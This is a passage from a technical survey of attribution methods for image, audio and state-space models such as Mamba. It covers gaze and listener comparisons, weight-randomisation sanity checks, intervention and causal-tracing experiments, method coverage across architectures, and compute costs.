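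Language models then turned the scores into short reports for doctors. The reports stated whether a missing test would change the prediction by at least ten percentage points, and these statements were right in 27% to 41% of cases. Checking each statement against the restored data and sending the errors back to the models for correction raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This check needs the missing test results, so it can't correct a report on a patient who has never had the test.

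## Comparison with human gaze and listening

Researchers also compare attribution maps with recordings of where people look in the same image, or ask listeners to rate audible explanations. Agreement with people is a sign of plausibility, and some studies contain enough data to check whether it correlates with faithfulness.

### The gaze study

Stefani and colleagues compared eye-tracking records with maps from three image classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and Vision Mamba-Base. They adapted each model to the same three tasks without training on gaze data. The viewers and their instructions differed between tasks.

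| Images | Number with gaze data | Viewers | What the viewers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 11,788 | 25 people with no knowledge of birds | compared two similar birds, then had 3 seconds to classify one |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 1,083 | one radiologist | read each X-ray without the patient's history |
| Faces (KDEF) | 120 | 20 students and staff | looked freely for 3 seconds |

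Stefani and colleagues rescale each attribution map $P$ and each gaze map $Q$ so that its values add up to 1. With $M = (P+Q)/2$, the first two measures are

$$\mathrm{JSS} = 1 - \tfrac12\sum_u P_u\log_2\frac{P_u}{M_u} - \tfrac12\sum_u Q_u\log_2\frac{Q_u}{M_u}, \qquad \mathrm{CSS} = 1 - \sum_u\frac{(P_u-Q_u)^2}{P_u+Q_u}.$$

Jensen-Shannon similarity (JSS), which ranges from 0 to 1, and Chi-square similarity (CSS), which ranges from −1 to 1, measure how much the attribution map and the gaze map overlap. The third measure, the Pearson correlation across pixels, is unaffected by the overall strength of a map and depends only on whether the two maps have high and low values in the same places.

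The table gives the averages on test images, in the order JSS / CSS / correlation. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps by running the network on altered inputs or activations instead of using gradients. "Frozen" means that training on the new task updated only the output layer and the class token.

| Model and method | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
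| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.51 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.37 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.73 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.54 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60 / 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.51 / 0.68 |
| ViT-Base, ViT LRP | 0.54 / 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.28 / 0.46 |
| ViT-Base (frozen), ViT LRP | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.56 / −0.04 | 0.44 / −0.02 / 0.28 |
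| Vision Mamba (frozen), MambaLRP | 0.34 / −0.36 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.87 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.28 / −0.11 |

On birds and faces, ResNet-50's maps are closest to human gaze and Vision Mamba's are furthest. On X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps overlap most with gaze, but their correlation with it is practically zero. The model was also the least accurate on that task, getting 64% of the test X-rays right, compared with 79% for ResNet-50 and 81% for the fully trained transformer.

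The published JSS values can't come from the printed formula. Under that formula, 1 − JSS is at most half of 1 − CSS, so Vision Mamba's JSS on X-rays would be at least 0.94. The values fit 1 minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with natural logarithms, which is the default in a widely used Python library. On that scale, two maps that don't overlap score 0.17 instead of 0.

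### High overlap without correlation

A map can overlap with gaze almost completely and still not correlate with it. Suppose, for example, that an image has four cells, and viewers spend 40% of their time on the first and 20% on each of the others. The scores below use the printed formulas and count the undefined correlation of a flat map as zero.

| Attribution map | JSS | CSS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
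| Flat: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Nearly flat: 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Peaked: 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1 |

The peaked map is the only one that identifies the cell people looked at most, but it has the lowest overlap because it puts too much weight on that cell. The flat map overlaps well with the gaze because the gaze is fairly evenly spread.

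Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result differently, concluding that Vision Mamba's map finds the right region and fails only to show how much each part of that region matters. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of correlation between that map and the gaze map. If both maps covered the same half of an X-ray and were zero elsewhere, they would be positively correlated even if their values within that half were unrelated. High overlap with no correlation suggests that both maps cover most of the image, which would not be surprising for a radiologist searching a whole chest.

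The correlation also shows how a blank map would compare. If $U$ is the flat map, then

$$\sum_u(P_u-Q_u)^2 = \sum_u(P_u-U_u)^2+\sum_u(Q_u-U_u)^2-2\sum_u(P_u-U_u)(Q_u-U_u).$$

The last sum is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are uncorrelated, so the squared difference from the gaze map is then larger for the attribution map than for the flat map. JSS and CSS weight the differences in other ways, but a flat map would probably have matched or beaten Vision Mamba's scores of 0.82 and 0.87.

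The frozen transformer shows a milder version of the same pattern. On X-rays, freezing raised its JSS from 0.48 to 0.65, and Stefani and colleagues conclude that freezing improves interpretability in medical imaging. But the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04 and accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, so the JSS may have risen only because the maps became flatter. On birds and faces, freezing lowered all three scores.

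Vision Mamba's X-ray scores are also less stable than the other models'. Its CSS was 0.73 on the training images and 0.87 on the 107 test images, while the other models' X-ray scores changed by at most 0.07. Stefani and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in MambaLRP.

### Separating the model from the method

Each architecture had its own attribution methods, so the differences in the table may come from the models, the methods or both. On X-rays, switching the same ResNet-50 from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised its CSS from 0.27 to 0.73. That increase is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 with Score-CAM and Vision Mamba.

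The methods also differ in resolution. The maps for ResNet-50 have 14 by 14 cells before enlargement and those for the transformer have 28 by 28, while MambaLRP gave scattered points on the faces. Gaze maps are smooth because the software blurs each fixation, so a coarse map has an advantage in the correlation regardless of what information the model used. Only MambaLRP returns negative scores, so setting them to zero does not affect the other methods.

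Stefani and colleagues may not have used the best version of MambaLRP, either. They describe a rule that freezes the output gate, and that rule did worse than the half-constant rule in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' removal tests.

The models also differed in training. Vision Mamba's inner layers stayed frozen and there was no fully trained version, which makes the frozen transformer the closest comparison. The frozen transformer's correlation with human gaze on birds was 0.57 and Vision Mamba's was 0.13, so freezing alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

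Stefani and colleagues also compared the models' maps with one another. The maps from ResNet-50 and the transformer had a correlation of 0.74 on birds and 0.70 on faces, but Vision Mamba's correlation with either was about 0.16 on birds and close to zero on the other two datasets. They take this as evidence that Mamba processes images by a fundamentally different visual logic, but a peculiarity of the attribution method, MambaLRP, could also produce these low correlations.

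Applying several methods to every model would help separate the two explanations. Occlusion with the same patches and Integrated Gradients with the same reference input would work on all three. If Vision Mamba's occlusion maps matched gaze as well as ResNet-50's did, the low scores on birds would be due to MambaLRP. If they matched it as poorly as before, the model would be the more likely cause. A single shared method isn't enough, because it may suit one architecture better. Stefani and colleagues cite a medical study by Alqutayfi and colleagues that used Grad-CAM for all its models. Experts found the convolutional networks' maps more coherent than the transformers', although the transformers were more accurate.

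Such a study would also need to train every model with the same procedure, reduce all maps to the same grid and blur them equally. Scores for a flat map and for a bright spot in the centre would give a lower limit. The agreement between different viewers' gaze would show how high a score is reasonable to expect, but the X-ray data can't provide this because only one radiologist took part.

### Listener studies

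Explanations of audio models are often sounds, so researchers play them to people. Parekh and colleagues asked 15 people to compare Listen to Interpret with SLIME, the version of LIME that scores rectangles of a spectrogram. Each person heard ten street recordings from sensors in New York, saw the predicted class and heard both explanations. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation corresponded to the part of the recording associated with that class.

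Listeners preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME for machinery impacts. The evidence for these preferences was strongest for music ($p < 0.005$) and weakest for alert signals ($p < 0.1$). Listeners had no clear preference for the other classes. The study can't show whether the preferred explanations were also more faithful, because SLIME has no score on the paper's faithfulness measure. Parekh and colleagues warn that an understandable explanation is not necessarily faithful.

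In the L-MAC study, Paissan and colleagues played nine recordings to 15 people, who gave each explanation a single rating from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the class. The listeners were told to consider audio quality too. Four recordings came from the Listen to Interpret website, along with that method's explanations of them. The other five were new mixtures of two sounds. The table compares these ratings with faithfulness scores from a larger set of mixtures. The second stage is the optional training with an added term for sound quality, and the stricter version applies that term to fewer recordings.

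| Explanation | Rating, website examples | Rating, new mixtures | Average increase | Average drop | Faithfulness on spectrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 4.8 | 0.39 |
| L-MAC, second stage | 59.8 | 66.7 | 37.6 | 10.7 | 0.34 |
| L-MAC, stricter second stage | 63.7 | 67.2 | 45.9 | 8.1 | 0.37 |
| Listen to Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 0.20 |

Listen to Interpret does worst both in listeners' ratings and on the faithfulness measures. Plain L-MAC is the most faithful version on every measure, but listeners rated it lowest of the three L-MAC versions. The ratings of those versions differ by less than five points on either set of recordings, which is weak evidence with only 15 listeners. Each rating also covers both the match and the audio quality, so it's impossible to tell which one listeners were responding to.

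In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the sound further. L-MAC reuses the phase of the original recording, which causes artefacts, so they built in parts of SepFormer, a network for separating sound sources, and produced the waveform directly. Nineteen people rated nine recordings on how well they matched the class and on audio quality. They preferred LMAC-TD's explanations to L-MAC's in two of the three settings tested.

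The preferred versions were about as faithful as L-MAC overall. On mixtures, one of them had a higher input fidelity than L-MAC (0.87 against 0.81) but a lower average gain (21 against 36). For noisy recordings, the L-MAC figures come from the earlier table, whose values seem to be about half what they should be. The same version has a reported input fidelity of 0.91 there, against 0.42 for L-MAC, but doubling the L-MAC figures removes most of that lead and gives L-MAC the higher average gain.

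In the third setting, the network that makes the mask receives only the recording, rather than the classifier's internal representations or a blend of the two. The classifier therefore influences the mask only during training, and changing it afterwards would not change the explanation. Listeners still rated these explanations about as highly as L-MAC's and above those of Listen to Interpret. On noisy recordings, their faithfulness on spectrograms was 0.42, the same as in the other two settings, though their average increase was lower.

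### What people can judge

Listeners can judge whether an explanation is clear enough to use. Even a faithful explanation is of little help to someone checking an alarm detector if it is full of artefacts, and only people can show how many artefacts make it unusable.

Listeners can't hear what the classifier used. The listener studies asked how well an explanation matched a named class, so a clean recording of a bark would get a high rating even if the classifier had responded to a click in the background. Parekh and colleagues also chose only recordings in which the predicted class was correct and audible. This let listeners answer the question, but it left out the classifier's errors, where a faithful explanation may well sound wrong. A more informative study would include errors and ask listeners to predict how the classifier will respond when part of the sound is missing.

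Comparisons with human gaze have a similar limit. A correlation of 0.74 on birds could mean that ResNet-50 and people use the same features, or only that both focus on the bird rather than the background. Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human gaze does not make a model or method better, but they also call gaze the ground truth and describe their scores as fidelity.

Disagreement between human gaze and attribution maps can suggest what to test. On the faces, people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps highlighted the mouth and cheeks. The viewers had no task, but the network had to classify expressions, for which the mouth may be the better cue. Covering the mouth and measuring the drop in the network's accuracy would test whether it relies on that cue, without using the gaze data.

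## Interventions inside the network and checks on the method itself

Some checks on an attribution method need neither labelled answers nor human judgement. For example, if an attribution map reflects what a network learned, erasing that learning should change the map.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on a model's trained weights. They computed a map for a trained image classifier, replaced the trained weights with random starting values, and computed the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they randomised one layer after another, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in all the others.

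Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same map regardless of how many layers were random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

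This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 4 and 1. A trained network with gradients of 2, −1, 1 and 2 gives them scores of 0, 0, 4 and 2. A random network with gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1 gives them scores of 0, 0, −8 and 1. Both networks give the pixels the same ranking by absolute score, although their gradients are unrelated. The waveform maps of Becker and colleagues, which mainly highlighted samples of large magnitude, could have the same weakness.

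Paissan and colleagues ran the cascading test on CLAP, the dual encoder for sound and text, using masks from their trained decoder and Grad-CAM++ maps. After they randomised three layers, the decoder's masks changed drastically, while the Grad-CAM++ maps stayed the same. The Grad-CAM++ map for a recording of a cat also didn't change when the prompt was "glass breaking", whereas the decoder returned an empty mask.

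Grad-CAM++ still did well when Paissan and colleagues used the maps as masks. On clean ESC-50 recordings with uncompressed spectrograms, the model gave the part Grad-CAM++ selected the same class as the full recording 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the decoder trained on all the available CLAP data. The average mask value was 0.35 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.10 for the decoder, so Grad-CAM++ may have preserved the class just by keeping enough of the sound. A method can therefore score well on input fidelity even if its maps hardly depend on the model's weights.

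The decoder's success in the randomisation test is weaker evidence than it appears. The decoder takes the audio encoder's internal representations as input, and randomising the encoder makes them unlike any it saw in training. Its masks would probably change even if it had only learned to extract familiar sounds. The version of LMAC-TD that takes only the recording as input would necessarily fail the same test, because randomising the encoder doesn't change the recording.

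The evidence for state-space methods seems indirect so far. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT, on which MambaLIFT builds, is sensitive to randomised weights in an image network. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over, because MambaLIFT adds its own rules for convolutions and the recurrence. The wavelet-based method in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) also passed the cascading test, again on an image classifier, ResNet-18.

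*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data distribution, so a failure may also reflect the images. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on tasks built so that each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Passing guarantees little, because a map of pure noise generated from the weights would also pass, since it would change completely when the weights are randomized.

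### Planting faults in the code

Kakati and Puhan checked their implementation of MambaLIFT by breaking it on purpose. They introduced four faults, one at a time:

- they swapped the directions in which the model scans the image;
- they left out the routes by which content passes through and around the recurrence;
- they used a wrong derivative for the SiLU at points where its input doesn't change;
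- they ran the backward pass through the recurrence at lower numerical precision.

The checks caught all four faults, but the SiLU fault left conservation intact. When a SiLU's input is the same in both runs, MambaLIFT's usual slope $\Delta y/\Delta x$ is undefined, so the method uses the derivative instead. Suppose a SiLU receives the sum of two inputs that change by 1 and −1, and the sum is zero in both runs. The correct derivative is 0.5, which gives the inputs scores of 0.5 and −0.5. If the code used 1 instead, the scores would be 1 and −1. Both pairs add up to zero, as conservation requires, so a conservation check would miss the error.

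The gradient-limit test revealed this fault. It moves the reference input towards the actual input and checks that MambaLIFT's multipliers approach the ordinary gradient, as they should when the two inputs are very close. The test only works with the convolution parameter $\gamma$ at zero, because the rule for positive $\gamma$ doesn't approach the gradient. Kakati and Puhan used $\gamma = 0.15$ for their main results, so the test can't confirm that the code for that rule is correct.

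### Resetting one mechanism at a time

A correctly coded attribution method can still assign relevance that doesn't predict how the network's output would change if part of the network were altered. To test this, Kakati and Puhan reset one mechanism in one block of VMamba-T to its value on the reference input, left everything else as it was, and recorded the drop in the class score. They then compared the drop with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to the mechanism.

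For selection, they reset the step size and the matrices $B$ and $C$, together and separately. For content, they reset the token's value where it enters the state, and for the skip path, they reset it where it bypasses the recurrence. For memory, they recomputed each state from the reference version of the previous state, so no difference could carry over between steps. The table gives the rank correlations between relevance and the drop in the class score for three kinds of reference input.

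| Mechanism reset | Noise | Blur | Mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Selection, all three parameters | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Only the step size | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Only $B$ | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Only $C$ | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Content | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Skip path | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Whole branch | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is strong, and those for memory and selection are slightly negative. Yet the ranking of blocks by memory relevance hardly changed between references (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99), so a fairly stable decomposition can still predict the effects of an intervention poorly.

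A product of two factors shows why. For $y = ab$, MambaLIFT's share for $a$ and the effect of resetting $a$ to its reference value are

$$R_a = \Delta a\,\frac{b^0+b}{2}, \qquad E_a = \Delta a\; b, \qquad E_a - R_a = \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The share of $a$ in the product $ab$ uses the average of the actual and reference values of $b$, while the effect of resetting $a$ to its reference value depends only on the actual value of $b$. Suppose $a$ goes from 0 to 2 and $b$ from 3 to −1, so that the product goes from 0 to −2. The shares are 2 for $a$ and −4 for $b$, which add up to −2. Resetting $a$ changes the output from −2 to 0, and resetting $b$ changes it from −2 to 6. Measured as the actual output minus the output after the reset, the effects are −2 for $a$ and −8 for $b$, which add up to −10. The share of $a$ therefore has the wrong sign as a prediction of the effect of resetting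 it.

The gap $\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b$ shrinks faster than the shares as the changes get smaller. In the same gradient limit as before, relevance and intervention effects in VMamba-T agreed to within 0.14%. The poor correlations therefore reflect the large change from a reference image to a photograph, and are unlikely to come from a coding error.

Effects inside the real network aren't additive either. The effect of resetting the whole branch on the class score differed by 0.54 to 0.93 from the sum of the separate effects of content, skip path and selection. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found something similar when they steered Mamba and RWKV language models towards certain behaviours. They added a steering vector to the activations, to the recurrent state, or to both. Adding it to both had less effect than the two separate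 effects summed, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

The largest conflict between relevance and intervention appeared when Kakati and Puhan reset memory in all blocks at once, on 250 images. With the noise references, MambaLIFT had assigned memory 30% of the class-score difference, but resetting memory raised the class score by 29% of that difference. With the blurred reference, memory's share was 56%, and resetting it lowered the score by 15%. Across images, memory's relevance still correlated with the effect of the reset at 0.42 to 0.45, so it helps identify images on which memory matters more, but it does not measure how much the score would fall without memory.

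The intervention is an imperfect standard because it creates combinations that never occur in normal use, such as content from a photograph with a step size computed from noise. This is also a common objection to covering part of an image. The result concerns how MambaLIFT divides relevance among mechanisms, not its pixel scores, so it doesn't contradict the method's large removal gap.

### Tracing facts through Mamba

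Work on factual recall starts from interventions and needs no attribution map. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used causal tracing on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and stored its hidden states. They then swapped in another subject, Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer, and restored one stored state at a time. The effect of a state $h$ is

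$$\mathrm{IE}_h = \frac{p^*_h - p^*}{p - p^*},$$

where $p$ is the probability of "basketball" for the original prompt, $p^*$ its probability after the swap, and $p^*_h$ its probability once $h$ has been restored. If these are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.45, restoring $h$ recovers half of the lost probability.

Across 400 facts, effects were large at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the late layers. Transformers show the same pattern. Restoring the output of the recurrence helped only at the late-layer location, much as restoring attention output does in a transformer.

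Sharma and colleagues also restored a state at the subject's last token while holding one route out of it at its value from the swapped prompt. In roughly the first 27 layers, blocking the gate did more damage than blocking the convolution and recurrence, but restoring the gate alone had very little effect. One would expect this because the two routes are multiplied together, so both factors have to be right. The results also give some support to MambaLRP's decision to send half of the relevance through the gate, since freezing the gate would assign that route no relevance.

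Attention knockout cuts the link between two positions to show how information moves between tokens. This is difficult in Mamba because the convolution and the SiLU mix neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. An alternative is to replace a token's input to the convolution with an average, which blocks its influence on all later tokens. In one experiment, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. Blocking the other tokens in the early-middle layers lowered it by up to 50%.

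*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* sets single entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero, in windows of nine consecutive layers. The experiments used 672 facts that Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2 all completed correctly. In every model, zeroing the entries that link the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer.

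Other links differed by architecture. GPT-2 relied on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. Sharma and colleagues found an early effect, but they blocked a token's influence on every later position. The two results could both hold if the relation reaches intermediate tokens early and the last token only later.

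The finer cut has its own limitation, because it leaves the convolution in place, which can still carry information between neighbouring tokens. Nine layers also make up 37.5% of the smallest model, so it is hard to tell where in that model the information moves.

### Whether attribution maps agree

The results of these experiments can be compared with published heatmaps of the same model, although the experiments don't test any heatmap directly. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* found that the first token had the highest implicit attention score in Falcon-Mamba-7B. But *Mamba Knockout* found that cutting the link from the first token to the last had little effect on that model's answers, although it clearly affected GPT-2's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it is consistent with the objection that an implicit attention weight doesn't account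 for the value it multiplies.

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This result is harder to match with any attribution map. If the link counts against the answer, Mamba-Attribution can't show it, because it discards negative values. But such a uniform jump could also mean that the cut puts the model into an abnormal state, and the paper doesn't explain the result.

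Some attribution methods for multimodal models already intervene inside the network. AtMan manipulates the attention of an image-text model, and one variant of LEAF-X removes attention layer by layer in speech models. Their maps should agree with a knockout experiment partly by construction, so agreement would be stronger support for a map from a gradient or readout method. The interventions in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* act on text positions, so they can't be compared with a map of the recording.

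Knockout could also test TAM's assumption that the maps of earlier words contaminate the current one and should be subtracted. For the caption with a plate and a fork, one could block attention from the position that predicts "fork" to the earlier word "plate" and leave its attention to the image intact. If the probability of "fork" hardly changed, the prediction didn't depend on attention to "plate", and removing the plate from the map would be justified. If the probability fell sharply, TAM would be removing something the model had used.

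## Coverage: which methods work on which architectures, and whether rankings carry over

The best-tested method for one architecture may not exist for another. The two tables below show where researchers have defined and tested the main attribution methods. "Tested" means someone ran the method on a trained model of that type and evaluated the result, whether good or bad. "Defined" means only that the formula applies or that someone has derived the rules. A dash means the method is neither defined nor tested in the papers behind the tables, though it may be elsewhere. Vision Mamba counts as Mamba-1 because it uses the same kind of block.

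| Method | Convolutional network | Transformer | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | VMamba | Other gated recurrent models | Attention-recurrence hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | tested | tested | defined | defined | defined | defined | defined |
| Gradient methods | tested | tested | tested | defined | tested | defined | defined |
| Grad-CAM | tested | tested | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attention rollout, plain or gradient-weighted | – | tested | – | – | – | – | – |
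| LRP without Mamba's rules | tested | tested | tested | – | tested | tested | – |
| Implicit attention | – | – | tested | tested | – | tested | defined in part |
| LaTIM | – | – | tested | tested | – | – | – |
| MambaLRP | – | – | tested | – | tested | – | – |
| MambaLIFT | – | – | – | – | tested | – | – |

Occlusion and gradient methods apply to almost every architecture because occlusion needs only the model's output and gradient methods need only its derivatives. The LRP entry for gated recurrent models is based on the LSTM experiments of Arras and colleagues. For implicit attention, Wolf and colleagues report results competitive with transformer explanation methods on architectures other than Mamba, but the entry doesn't mean that they tested every model for which they derived implicit attention.

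Pitorro and Treviso write that MambaLRP is defined only for Mamba-1, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that its rules apply to other models with similar components, citing the Mamba-2 paper as an example. Extending MambaLRP to Mamba-2 seems to require few changes. Mamba-2 computes its recurrence parameters directly from the block's input instead of from the convolution's output, but MambaLRP treats those parameters as constants anyway. Mamba-2 also adds a normalisation step after the gate, and MambaLRP already has a rule for a similar step. The extended method would still need to be tested on Mamba-2.

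MambaLIFT's single entry covers only the VMamba versions that Kakati and Puhan used, which have a state of one number per channel and no output gate. They say that the method remains to be established for larger states, gated versions and other selective models. An output gate would add another product for the two-factor rule to divide, and the earlier results for MambaLRP suggest that the treatment of that product matters.

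The second table covers systems that take in sound or combine modalities.

| Method | Audio classifier | Speech recogniser | Dual encoder | Multimodal language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion and random masking | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Gradient methods | tested | defined | defined | tested |
| Grad-CAM and variants | tested | – | tested | tested |
| LRP | tested | defined | defined | tested |
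| Attention maps | – | defined | – | tested |
| Trained masks | tested | – | tested | – |
| Scores for pairs of inputs | – | – | tested | – |
| Readout of image tokens | – | – | – | tested |
| Methods for state-space layers | – | – | – | defined in part |

Masking is the only approach with a test in every column. The entries do not show differences in what people tested. For speech recognisers, for example, the masking entry covers both SPES and the phoneme experiments of Wu and colleagues, while the LRP entry is based only on a statement that a set of rules covers Whisper's operations.

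### Audio Mamba and hybrid models

Neither table covers audio versions of Mamba. The audio methods above come from work on convolutional networks and transformers, and the Mamba methods come from work on text, images and video. Some of these methods could be combined. For example, the Fourier layers of Vielhaben and colleagues sit in front of a network and need only relevance scores for the waveform, which MambaLRP could supply. Someone would still have to check that the resulting attributions are faithful, particularly since audio produces much longer sequences than the images in MambaLRP's tests.

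Hybrids matter more in practice, because many recent language models mix attention with recurrence. Pitorro and Treviso note that such models often outperform those built from either part alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

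The "defined in part" entry for hybrids comes from Griffin, which has both attention and recurrent layers. Wolf and colleagues derive weights only for the recurrent layers. In the second table, the partial entry comes from *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*. It uses implicit attention to discard video tokens, which does not test the scores as explanations.

Some hybrid models alternate attention and Mamba layers. Rollout could multiply the attention layers' matrices by the Mamba layers' implicit attention matrices, but Mamba's implicit weights, unlike softmax weights, are not normalised. Without rescaling, the Mamba layers could dominate the attribution map only because their weights are larger.

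Other hybrids combine attention and recurrence in one layer. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) convert Llama, Qwen and Olmo models to this design by replacing each attention block with two parallel branches. One branch applies attention only to a window of recent tokens and the first four tokens of the text. The other is an mLSTM, a recurrence with an input gate $i$ and a forget gate $f$. A learned gate $o_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two.

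Unrolling the recurrence gives exact token weights for this block too. If $s_{tj}$ is the attention weight of token $j$ at position $t$, and $v_j$ is the token's value, the mixed output is

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t}\big[o_t\,m_{tj}+(1-o_t)\,s_{tj}\big]v_j, \qquad m_{tj}=\frac{i_j\,(f_{j+1}\cdots f_t)\,\phi(q_t)^{\top}\phi(k_j)}{\sum_{j'\le t} i_{j'}\,(f_{j'+1}\cdots f_t)\,\phi(q_t)^{\top}\phi(k_{j'})}.$$

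Here $q$ and $k$ are the queries and keys of ordinary attention, and $\phi$ is a learned function with positive values. The division makes the mLSTM weights sum to 1, so the two branches are on the same scale.

A map of the attention branch alone would be badly misleading, because every token outside the window except the first four would look irrelevant. Suppose that $o_t = 0.6$, that a distant token has weights of 0.4 in the mLSTM and 0 in the attention branch, and that a recent token has weights of 0.1 and 0.5. Their combined weights are 0.24 and 0.26, but the map would show 0 and 0.5.

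These weights have the same weakness as Mamba's implicit attention, since they are computed with the gates held fixed and without the size of $v_j$. An LRP method would also need a rule for $o_t$, which raises one branch while lowering the other. Freezing $o_t$ would conserve relevance, but freezing Mamba's output gate would too, and that did worse than the half-constant rule in removal tests.

Converted models could also help compare attribution methods. A converted model starts with the original's embeddings and feed-forward weights, and Hauzenberger and colleagues report that it recovers most of the original's performance in many settings. If a method produced very different maps for the two models when they gave the same answer, running occlusion on both would help show whether the models rely on different parts of the input or the method behaves differently on each architecture.

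### Kernels, memory, cost and access

Even a well-defined method may not run on the code people use. Fast Mamba implementations compute the recurrence in a fused kernel, a single program on the graphics processor that returns the outputs without storing every intermediate state. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues timed six methods on the 130-million-parameter Mamba with and without such kernels. The table gives seconds per biography on an A100 processor.

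| Method | Without fused kernels | With fused kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.76 | 0.034 |
| SmoothGrad | 22.98 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.81 | 0.97 |
| Attention rollout | 2.16 | – |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.67 | – |
| MambaLRP | 0.43 | 0.031 |

The paper doesn't explain the two missing times, but the likely reason is that both methods need the implicit attention matrix, which the kernel never forms. MambaLRP needs only a gradient with the recurrence parameters held constant, so it can detach them before they enter the kernel and use the kernel unmodified. It runs 14 times faster with the kernel than without it. MambaLIFT can't use the unmodified kernel because its rules need the hidden states from both the actual and the reference run. For their conservation audit, Kakati and Puhan computed the recurrence step by step and stored every state.

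Implicit attention also uses a lot of memory. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the matrices for the Mamba model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024 would take up nearly 200 GB at four bytes per number, assuming one matrix per unit of width. Averaging each layer's matrices before moving on to the next layer reduces this to about 4 GB at a time, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples the memory needed.

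Propagation methods store activations and gradients, so their memory use depends on the model and the length of the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes more time because it discards some activations and recomputes them when needed.

Kakati and Puhan measured both time and memory on a graphics card with 8 GB.

| Method | Seconds, VMamba-T | Seconds, VMamba-B | GB, VMamba-T | GB, VMamba-B |
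|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 0.191 | 0.510 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | 8.66 | 12.9 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| MambaLIFT, four references together | 3.17 | 6.77 | 2.26 | 5.14 |

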